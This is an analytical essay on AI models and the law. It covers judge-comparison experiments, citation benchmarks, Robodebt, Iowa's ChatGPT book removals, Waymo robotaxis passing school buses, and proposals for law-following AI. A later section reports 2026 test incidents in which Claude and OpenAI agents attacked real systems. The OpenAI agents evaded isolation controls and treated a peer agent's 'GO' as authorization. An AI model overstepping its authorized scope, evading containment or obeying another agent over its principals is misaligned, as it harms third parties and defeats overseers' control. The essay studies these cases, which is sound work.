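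The first of Arbel's three studies concerned negligence. Under a standard economic test, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a shop could spend $100 on a mat to prevent a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury. The expected harm is $500, so on this test the shop should buy the mat even if no other shop has one. In the study, whether a precaution was customary affected the judgments of both people and models more than whether it was efficient. This is informative because a model that only repeated textbooks would presumably have favored efficiency.

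In the second study, some models reproduced laypeople's formalistic attitude to contracts, which differs from that of lawyers. The third study concerned consent obtained by a lie, either about what a person is agreeing to or about some other fact. People perceive more consent in the second case, although she would have refused in both had she known the truth, and the models showed the same pattern.

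Arbel calls the findings preliminary, and results varied among models and topics. The models generally responded to the same factors as people but often weighted them differently. An agent will still agree with people when custom and cost favor the same conclusion. But when the two conflict, a person who gives slightly more weight to custom and an agent that gives slightly more to cost will reach opposite conclusions. Such conflicts are likely to be common in cases that reach a court.

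An accurate prediction of public opinion can also be legally wrong. Lawyers disagree about whether the "reasonable person" reflects how people behave or how they should. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not equipping their boats with working radios, although few operators did so at the time. An agent that had learned to follow custom would have made the same choice as the owners. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence but is never strictly the measure of it.

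### Models against federal judges

Arbel studied how models interpret a flexible standard. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran at the University of Chicago ran two experiments to test whether models follow the law when a sympathetic party gives them a reason not to.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on a language model an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 U.S. federal judges. Each participant decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The case file had four versions, which varied how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The sympathetic details were legally irrelevant, so a strict judge would respond only to the precedent.

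In Posner and Saran's experiment, precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in an earlier run behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, without success.

They nevertheless considered the judges' behavior a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also argued that anyone who ranks GPT-4o above the judges must rank students above them too, an argument that Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes with some amusement. It works only if experience on the bench improves a judge's decisions in cases like this one, which the experiment can't establish. The experiment also can't establish whether the judges who favored the sympathetic defendant were exercising wisdom or bias. The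 result for the judges is also imprecise, because the 31 judges were divided among four versions of the file, with only about eight per version.

The second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a drier problem. Participants imagined that they were judges in Wyoming or South Dakota, hearing a lawsuit over a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska, and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Wyoming has a fixed rule that selects the law of the place where the injury occurred, while South Dakota has a looser standard that favors the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The original experiment also varied which party was more sympathetic.

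GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, though some other models made errors. The judges were correct 52% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing at random between the two possible states.

"Correct" here means what the doctrine requires on a straightforward reading. Posner and Saran point out that under a standard such as South Dakota's, a judge who departs from that reading may be using the discretion the law gives her. Discretion can't explain mistakes under Wyoming's rule, which gives her none. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment probably understates how well courts handle technical questions like this one, because in practice judges can rely on clerks and the parties' lawyers to work through them.

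According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training on the "official story" of law. Written opinions present their results as following from rules, whatever else moved the judge, so a model trained on them learns to explain decisions that way. COHUBICOL complained of this same gap in legal texts, but it may be an advantage for an agent that is supposed to obey the law, since a city would rather have its delivery robots learn how judges justify decisions than how often they bend the rules.

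### Law or justice, but rarely both

The landlord's agent has to follow her written policy and also treat people fairly. Suppose the policy is to reject late applications, and an applicant is one day late because she was in the hospital. A human clerk, weighing both the deadline and the hardship, might accept her application but reject one that was three weeks late for the same reason.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) looked for this kind of balancing in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in total. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges. All participants read short cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice.

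The people gave weight to both the legal rule and justice, much as Struchiner's volunteers did with text and purpose. The models largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their reasons, when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rule when told to decide according to justice. Requiring reasons or showing precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. Telling the models to consider how sympathetic a party was, or asking them to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

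These results are more consistent with Arbel's than they may seem. The models he tested could pick up on custom and other social cues when asked for a lay judgment about reasonableness, and the models in Katz and Zamir's study could decide by justice when told to. Models of that generation evidently had some grasp of both law and justice, and the instruction determined which they applied. A developer who tells an agent to "follow the law" may therefore suppress the agent's sensitivity to unfairness. It remains uncertain whether a more careful instruction could get a model to really balance law and justice, and all three models now have successors.

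The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Low variation is normally good, because an applicant's chances shouldn't depend on which clerk opens her file. But if the common answer is wrong, one model that screens for a thousand landlords will wrongly turn away the same kind of applicant at all of them. Ten clerks who each interpret "late" in their own way will make more scattered mistakes, which applicants may discover by comparing notes.

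Models that are each consistent can still disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether to break a contract for a better deal. Suppose a seller has promised a machine to one buyer for $10,000, and a second buyer offers $15,000. If breaking the promise costs the first buyer $2,000, the seller can compensate him fully and still be $3,000 ahead. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with this, because they regard a contract as an option to perform or pay, while others consider the breach a wrong that money can't repair.

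GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. Both companies' models presumably learned from the same scholarly debate, so each seems to reflect a settled position on one side of a human dispute rather than an alien way of categorizing the world. A user who picks one of these models probably doesn't know that she is also picking a side in that dispute.

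### Clear rules and wrong citations

The experiments so far involve words whose meaning people dispute. If that were the only obstacle, models should do very well on detailed, public and unambiguous rules. Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, tested this on the *Bluebook*, the standard manual of American legal citation, which has more than 500 pages of rules about abbreviations, the order of elements, italics and small capitals.

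The 2,058 questions came from legal writing textbooks and from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review*. For 914 of them, a model received complete and accurate information about a source and had to write the full citation. For the other 1,144, it had to supply one missing piece of a citation. The six models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so these results are among the most recent on any kind of legal rule.

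On average, the models produced a fully correct citation 42.6% of the time, ranging from 22.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3% for Claude Opus 5. By default, the models answered without extended reasoning. When Dahl and Martínez turned on GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mode at a medium setting, its accuracy rose only from 42.2% to 47.5%.

The scoring was strict, since a misplaced italic counted the same as a wrong court. If a citation has ten elements and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others, the whole citation will be right only about 43% of the time. A model can therefore know most of the rules and still score low. But many of the errors were substantive. In reasoning mode, GPT-5.6 Sol still got more than a third of the law review citations wrong when Dahl and Martínez ignored typeface.

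Some mistakes also depended on facts about the world. For a Kentucky case from 1909, a model wrote "Ky. Ct. App.," the natural abbreviation for the Kentucky Court of Appeals. The correct form is "Ky." because the *Bluebook* reserves the state's abbreviation alone for its highest court, and the Court of Appeals was Kentucky's highest court until 1976. The model had to classify the court correctly to follow even this clerical rule.

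Dahl and Martínez also entered OpenAI's o3 in the citation exams that five law reviews use to choose student editors, switching to GPT-5 for one exam after OpenAI withdrew o3. This part of the study is older than the rest. The model scored below every successful candidate at four schools. At the fifth, it beat one successful candidate but fell below a separate minimum score. Successful candidates are a demanding comparison, however. At the largest school, the model ranked 131st of 291 applicants, ahead of more than half. At another, it came last of 119.

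In most of these failures, the model didn't know the rule or made a mistake in carrying it out. An agent might break a clear law in the same way. These failures don't fit any of the three explanations for a robot on the lawn, because in most cases the model had no unusual interpretation of the rule, no false information about the source, and no reward for breaking the rule.

Giving the models the text of the rules raised accuracy to only 63.1%. Accuracy reached up to 85.5% with a combined system, in which a language model extracts the elements of a citation, such as the parties, the court and the date, and an ordinary program arranges them according to encoded rules. This system divides the work as the run-time checkers do and has the same weakness, since the program will correctly format the court's name even if the model has extracted the wrong court.

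### Facts that arrive already classified

GPT-5's perfect score on choice of law and the models' poor scores on citations suggest that performance depends heavily on the form of the task. The judge experiments use vignettes, short written cases that contain everything needed for a decision. The vignette about the car accident gives the state where it happened, so GPT-5 did not have to determine it. In a real lawsuit, somebody has to establish this from evidence such as a police report, a witness who remembers a gas station, or a phone's location record. That could be difficult if the accident happened close to the border between Kansas and Nebraska.

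The examples used throughout the debate about machines and law also supply facts that an agent would have to establish for itself. A model that reads "a delivery robot, which the city classifies as a vehicle, arrives at a park that bans vehicles" will conclude that the robot must stay out, but a robot at the gate gets camera images and a map, which don't show how the city classifies it. A model that reads "the tenant won her eviction case" will disregard the case, but an agent that screens tenants gets a docket with the word "dismissed" and perhaps a settlement on another page.

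To follow a rule, an agent must notice that the rule is relevant, classify the facts correctly and apply the rule to them. If it applies rules perfectly but notices only 90% of the occasions for doing so, and classifies the facts correctly in 90% of those, it will reach the right result through the rule only 81% of the time. A vignette supplies the relevant rule and the classified facts, so it tests only the last step. A model that scores 100% on vignettes could still do much worse when it has to take all three steps itself.

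A vignette also gives the model no reason to break the rule. A model playing the judge gains nothing by deciding for one driver or the other, whereas a delivery robot delivers its groceries faster if it crosses the lawn. How strictly a model applies the law to other people's disputes is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent will disregard a law that stands in the way of its own goal.

Repeating a published experiment also risks testing a model on material from its training data. Spamann and Klöhn's findings appeared in 2016, years before the models that took the test, so a model may have encountered the case, the design and commentary on what a strict judge would decide. Reading the model's written reasons can't rule this out because, as Posner observed in his lecture, those reasons may not be what produced its decision.

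*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, using recordings, images and documents. The model must work out what happened, decide which offense the facts amount to without being told the charge, and propose an outcome and a sentence. Lawyers wrote three reference judgments for each case. One gives the court's actual decision, another applies the statute with no regard for the circumstances, and the third relies on grounds the law doesn't support. Tu and colleagues then measured which of the three each model's outcome was closest to.

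The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show in how many of the 128 evaluation cases each model's outcome was closest to one of the two faulty judgments.

| Model | Not closest to the court's decision | Closest to rigid application | Closest to unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
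| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 26 | 58 |

Of the four commercial models' 53 errors, 39 were toward rigid application, which resembles what Katz and Zamir found. But the commercial models erred fairly rarely, and in most cases their outcomes were closest to that of a court that had weighed the circumstances. Gemini's split of seven to five could also easily be chance. The three open models erred much more often and mostly in the other direction, so formalism isn't a fixed trait of language models.

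The results also suggest that the best current models can classify facts when someone has assembled the evidence. GPT-5.6 named the exact charge in 89% of cases, but each file included background, candidate statutes and comparable precedents, which made the task easier. The measure compares only outcomes and sentences, so a model could match the court for bad reasons. The models may also have learned about some of the cases in training, since these were concluded cases with public recordings, although Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names.

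Tu and colleagues report a result that bears directly on vignettes. They built a system of cooperating agents on Qwen3.8-27B, then removed parts of it to see what mattered. Replacing each recording with a written description lowered average accuracy by 24 points, more than twice the drop from any other change. Apparently, either the descriptions left out something the decision depended on, or the system made worse use of it in written form. In both cases, a result obtained with a summary of the evidence didn't carry over to the evidence itself.

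The landlord can check for this difference herself. She gives the agent 100 court files twice, once with the winner named at the top and once with only the docket and the papers. If the agent handles 99 correctly with the winner named and 88 without, at least 11 of its mistakes come from misreading the files rather than misapplying her policy. Tests that always named the winner would not have revealed those mistakes.

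## What deployed systems have done with legal terms and limits

The landlord could separate two kinds of mistake because she already knew who had won each case. When a deployed system breaks a rule, investigators have to work backwards from the outcome to find out whether it misread the rule, had the facts wrong or disregarded a rule it understood. A few incidents are documented well enough to attempt this.

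### A year's income divided by 26

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a program, now known as Robodebt, to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. Recipients reported their income each fortnight, and the law required it to be assessed that way. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes how the system checked these reports against the annual income on people's tax returns. To compare the two, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year, a method called income averaging. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, it issued a debt notice without human oversight.

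Suppose a student earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Her tax return shows A$26,000, which averaging turns into A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also that, in a simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
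|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$200 | A$200 |

She claimed benefits only while she had no work, so she was entitled to all of the A$7,800 she received. Averaging implies that she was entitled to only A$2,600 for those fortnights, so she appears to owe A$5,200. Her reports and tax return are both accurate, and the error arises only when the program divides by 26.

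The same calculation would be correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption is unlikely to hold for people who don't work standard full-time hours, and averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

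Under the Robodebt scheme, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme's use of averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on how to assess income. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. She was more startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public interest.

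The program's error was factual, because a payslip for each fortnight would have settled what the student earned. One could also say that whoever wrote the formula redefined "income in a fortnight" as a twenty-sixth of a year's income, without the agreement of anyone with the power to change the law. Hildebrandt warns about this kind of proxy, although this one was simple division and involved no machine learning.

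The officials' failure was different and looks like disregard for the law. The inquiry heard evidence that they ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme continued. A better formula would have corrected the student's debt but would not have made officials listen to the tribunal.

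### Nineteen library books

In May 2023, Iowa's governor signed a law that requires school library materials to be "age-appropriate." The law's definition, quoted in Education Week (2023), excludes any material with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act." Another part of the state's code defines "sex act," but Book Riot's *Districts Are Turning to AI to Ban Books* (2023) reported that Iowa gave schools almost no further guidance and expected them to comply within weeks.

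The Mason City school district used ChatGPT to help decide which library books to remove. Bridgette Exman, one of its administrators, described the procedure in Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*. She and her colleagues listed commonly challenged books and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" If it answered yes, they moved the book from the shelves to storage. *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why* (Hagy, 2023) reports that they removed 19 books this way.

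Exman considered "age-appropriate" pretty subjective and the question about sex acts more objective. The second question does look more like a rule than a standard, but it still requires interpretation if, for example, a character in a novel recalls in one sentence, without details, that someone assaulted her. Two librarians who have both read the sentence could disagree about whether it describes a sex act, and the answer decides whether the book stays.

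ChatGPT could have misunderstood the term "sex act" by using its everyday meaning instead of the definition in Iowa's code, which the question didn't include. It could also have had the facts wrong. The question gave a book's title but none of its text, so the model had to rely on whatever it had learned about the book in training and might have confused it with another novel. Nobody can tell from a plain yes which mistake the model made, or whether it made one. To find out, somebody would have to read the book, which the district was trying to avoid. Disregard for the law is the only failure that seems unlikely, because the administrators wanted to obey it and the model gained nothing from either answer.

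Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the Mason City case as an early example of a language model settling the meaning of a term that has several legitimate interpretations. They argue that this differs from an official doing the same because people put many questions to the same model, tend to treat its reply as final, and usually can't trace or appeal its reasoning. These are good reasons to worry about the procedure, but the administrators contributed to the problem by asking a yes-or-no question and acting on every yes. Even if the model had explained both sides of a borderline case, the procedure had only two outcomes and could not have used the explanation.

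Gur-Arieh and her colleagues also write that the district screened its entire catalogue, but Exman described a much shorter list. Books that nobody had challenged never reached ChatGPT. People had already decided which books the law might apply to, so the case doesn't test whether ChatGPT would have found others.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after media coverage of one incident. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car in Atlanta stopped beside a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around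 the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side.

A car could pass a bus illegally because its cameras missed the lights, because nobody had given it the rule, or because it ranked something else above the rule when it planned its route. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

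If this is right, the cars had detected the buses and were applying the rule when they slowed or stopped. They then failed in prediction and planning. They made a mistake about facts when they predicted that they were obstructing a bus that was letting children on or off. They also put the wrong duty first, since a driver who really is in a bus's way must still wait while the stop arm is out. Researchers who formalize traffic law deal with such conflicts by ranking the rules. A wrong ranking is closest to a failure of meaning, because it treats the duty to stop as having an exception that the law doesn't contain. By November 17, Waymo had corrected the ranking in all 3,067 affected vehicles, so that they would no longer put getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus.

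An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, two months after the update, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

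The human assistant made a factual error in answering the car's plain-English question, and the car seems to have applied the rule correctly to that false answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant said no. Relying on a human didn't ensure a correct classification, even though it is far easier to judge whether red lights are flashing than whether a tenant "won" a settled case.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The regulator's count is worrying but doesn't prove that the update failed, because the faulty software was on the road for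 about two months before the update and almost a year has passed since. More incidents could have happened after the update even if the rate fell.

The public accounts don't give enough information to calculate a violation rate. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the original fault, which would be 1.2% of encounters if its cars met 1,000 stopped school buses in that period, or 0.012% if they met 100,000. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, but neither the recall report nor the NTSB's account gives it. Citations also miss some violations, including the first one that Waymo later traced to the fault. The incidents don't show that the cars are worse than human drivers either, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning.

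### What Claude took to be real

The most detailed records of how AI agents treat limits come from tests that went wrong in 2026, when agents broke into the systems of real organizations. They weren't working for customers, and developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' hacking skills. The limits were the boundaries of a test, although unauthorized access to a computer is also generally a crime.

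Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a piece of hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and they set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests, Claude did have internet access, and in six test runs it found and attacked real systems.

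| Model | Runs | What it concluded about its target | What it did then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | That it was real, and in two runs that it must be part of the exercise anyway | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | That it might be real, then that it was simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | That it was simulated, then that it was real | Stopped |

The research model is the easiest to classify. Its facts were wrong, and it stopped when it corrected them, though Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

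Mythos 5 also seems to have been wrong about the facts. It understood the limit, since it reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the date as 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic remarks that the lengths the model had to go to would probably have alerted a human participant. A person who badly wants to finish a task may accept poor evidence that no limit applies. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether the model did something similar or made an honest mistake.

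The four Opus 4.7 runs are harder to classify. In two, the model knew that the company was real but decided that the exercise must include it, misreading what the testers had authorized. The instructions made this mistake easier by setting no limits. Anthropic suggests that this assumption explains every run that continued against a system the model knew was real, but its detailed account attributes the assumption to only two of the four. In the other two, the model may have disregarded a limit it recognized.

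Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is plausible for the runs in which Claude had been misled about the internet, but Anthropic is judging its own product. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the misconfiguration behind the six earlier runs can't explain this case. But we don't know from this what the model thought its instructions allowed, so we can't tell whether it misunderstood them, was mistaken about the facts, or disregarded them.

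Anthropic found the six runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Claude may never have come across a real system in most of those runs, so this figure is not the rate at which it oversteps a limit. Claude stopped in one of the six runs, but that doesn't measure how often it stops, because all six resulted in unauthorized access to a real system. A run in which it recognized such a system and turned back at once would not be among them.

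### What OpenAI's agents took to be allowed

OpenAI had a larger incident in July, when agents taking a similar test got around the controls meant to isolate them. They exchanged messages without permission and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

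One agent, already taking part in the attack, wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized," then added, "Yet goal solution." The attack continued. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to an agent disregarding a limit, because the agent described its situation accurately and identified the limit, though with some hedging, before weighing it against its goal.

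Another agent paused after reasoning that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face. A fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent welcomed this as authorization and carried on. It understood that it needed permission, but it either misunderstood what counts as authorization or got the facts wrong by thinking that a person in charge had sent the message. OpenAI says more generally that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them.

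Some agents refused. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and did not take part, and another told a colleague not to email the owner of some data without explicit consent. In these passages, the agents used "scope," "unauthorized" and "consent" much as a human employee would, but they differed over whether to act on them.

OpenAI selected the passages. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at the company's offices forming their own view, which they published in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says its agents went on to attack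 the company's own systems until July 19.

Even a complete transcript would not establish why an agent acted. The agent that paused wrote that authorization had arrived, but it might have continued without any message and cited this one for convenience. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent 100 times from the moment it paused and showing it the "GO" message in only half of the runs. If it continued in 45 of the 50 runs with the message and 5 of the 50 without, the message was the main reason it continued. If it also continued in 43 of the runs without the message, its stated reason would explain very little, because it would usually have continued anyway.

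OpenAI has reported one comparison of roughly this kind. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it during such an exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. So an agent's readiness to cross a limit depends heavily on its setting, and a model that broke into Hugging Face under test conditions might rarely do anything similar in an office. But because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, we can't tell whether the model understood its limits differently, cared more about them, or had fewer opportunities to cross them.

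## Who settles what a rule means for an AI agent

Investigators may never establish what some of OpenAI's agents took their instructions to allow. Legal systems face the same uncertainty about people, but a court can bind someone without changing his mind. A scooter rider may still believe that the park sign doesn't cover scooters, but if a court upholds his fine, he must pay it and walk the scooter next time. Whether courts can bind AI agents in the same way depends on what this requires of the losing side.

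### Final decisions and infallible ones

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, but they sometimes disagree, so they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player's own view of the score then has no official effect, but the scorer must still apply the same rule and can apply it wrongly. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion," a game in which the scorer could never make a mistake because the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

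Hart argued that a supreme court has the last word on what the law is but can still get it wrong. He was answering people who claimed that the law is simply what courts say it is. He compared the court to the scorer in a game. Players can tolerate occasional mistakes by the scorer, but if the scorer usually ignores the scoring rule, they are playing a different game.

Suppose a court rules that the delivery robot is a vehicle. The robot's own model may restrict "vehicle" to machines that carry people, but the robot can still stay out of the park, just as the scooter rider walks his scooter. Its categories don't have to match the city's for the ruling to bind it. But it must recognize who has authority, put the ruling ahead of its own view, and work out which cases the ruling covers. One of OpenAI's agents failed to recognize who had authority when it mistook another agent's message for permission.

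That last task is the hardest, because a ruling is another text to interpret. If the court held that "a wheeled delivery robot is a vehicle," the ruling would not settle whether the company's next robot is a vehicle if it walks on legs. The court can decide that too, but only after somebody brings a case. Suppose a city's robots make 200,000 trips a day and one trip in 10,000 raises a question that no ruling has answered. That is 20 new questions a day, far more than any court could hear. The court's final authority therefore works best with agents that already classify most cases as the court would.

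### Appeal, precedent and sanctions

Courts rely on several devices to make their readings stick, and these require different things of an agent.

| Device | What it does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Replaces a wrong decision | Somebody who can detect the decision and reverse its effects |
| Precedent | Extends a ruling to later cases | An agent that people can correct, and that applies the correction to similar cases |
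| Sanctions | Give a reason to obey | An agent that a penalty can deter, or an owner who controls it |

A rejected applicant can appeal even if the screening agent understands nothing about the appeal. She needs to know why the agent turned her down and to win before someone else moves into the apartment.

Getting an AI agent to follow a new precedent takes more work than getting a person to follow it. A human landlord who hears that a court has treated dropped cases as wins for the tenant will normally change her practice. An agent whose model was trained before the ruling will have no information about it unless the developer retrains the model, the operator adds the ruling to the agent's instructions, or the agent looks it up. Even then, the landlord should test the agent on similar files, since it might repeat the ruling correctly and still count a case that the other side dropped in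 exchange for a payment.

Sanctions have the least direct effect on software. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. They point out that an agent built only to do what its principal intends would, by default, lack a human official's fear of prison, concern for reputation, dislike of litigation and personal morality. (A principal is the person or organization an agent works for.)

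A fine can still deter the landlord, who can replace her agent. Some workshop participants thought such liability would give private companies enough reason to control their agents. Others doubted it because insurers will pay many of the claims, and cyber insurance doesn't seem to have improved companies' security much. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials. According to the workshop report, liability is already a weaker check on government officials than on private actors, partly because of legal immunities.

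### Duties for the agent itself

One response is to build obedience to the law into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require people to design agents that fulfill them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen," which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever doing so helps their principals and they expect to get away with it. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, because getting caught would hurt its principal.

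O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating the AI agent as a "legal actor," which can act and owe duties even if it has no rights, rather than as a legal person. A small child is roughly the reverse, with many rights and few duties. Some object that AI systems are merely tools. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

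Many legal duties also depend on a state of mind. Under a model criminal code, for example, making a false written statement to obtain property is a deceptive business practice only if the person knows the statement is false or is reckless about it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could comply by never making such false statements. This avoids a dispute over what the agent "knew," but people could still dispute what counts as misleading, because the offense also covers misleading statements.

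The duty to obey the law would take priority over the principal's orders. This has a precedent in agency law, under which a human agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues consider their case strongest for government AI agents, and think it may be right to require proof that such an agent follows the law before deployment. They would give priority to constitutional law, central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, and accept that obeying every law may be too burdensome.

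Older proposals assumed that engineers would translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read the laws themselves, look up changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They prefer law to ethics as a constraint partly because law has procedures for resolving disputes about what it means. But an agent needs some way to act before those procedures are complete.

### Predicting what a court would decide

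An agent could rely on its own best reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions, and that acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would probably decide. The delivery robot would then predict whether the local court would call it a vehicle, using its own idea of a vehicle only as evidence of how the court would rule.

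A player can believe that a scoring rule has a correct application and still plan around how the scorer will probably rule. Predicting the scorer therefore does not turn the game into "scorer's discretion," in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly distinguish using predictions under uncertainty from the theory that law *is* a prediction of what courts will do, which has many critics.

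When the agent predicts a legal outcome, it must not count every way it could influence that outcome. If it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon, it might correctly predict that its principal would escape punishment, but its conduct would still be illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the right kind of prediction to an "Erie guess," in which a US federal court estimates how a state's highest court would rule on a point of state law. The federal judge may base the estimate on the state court's past decisions, but not on a belief that one of its members takes bribes.

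Some questions never reach a court, including many about what the executive branch may do. Widespread use of law-following agents could add to them. Suppose the robot puts the chance that a court would call it a vehicle at 70% and stays out. Every copy of its software makes the same estimate, so no robot enters the park, the city never fines anyone and no court tests the estimate, even if it is wrong. The company could ask a court to rule in advance where procedure allows it, but it has to want the answer enough to pay for a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for law to develop.

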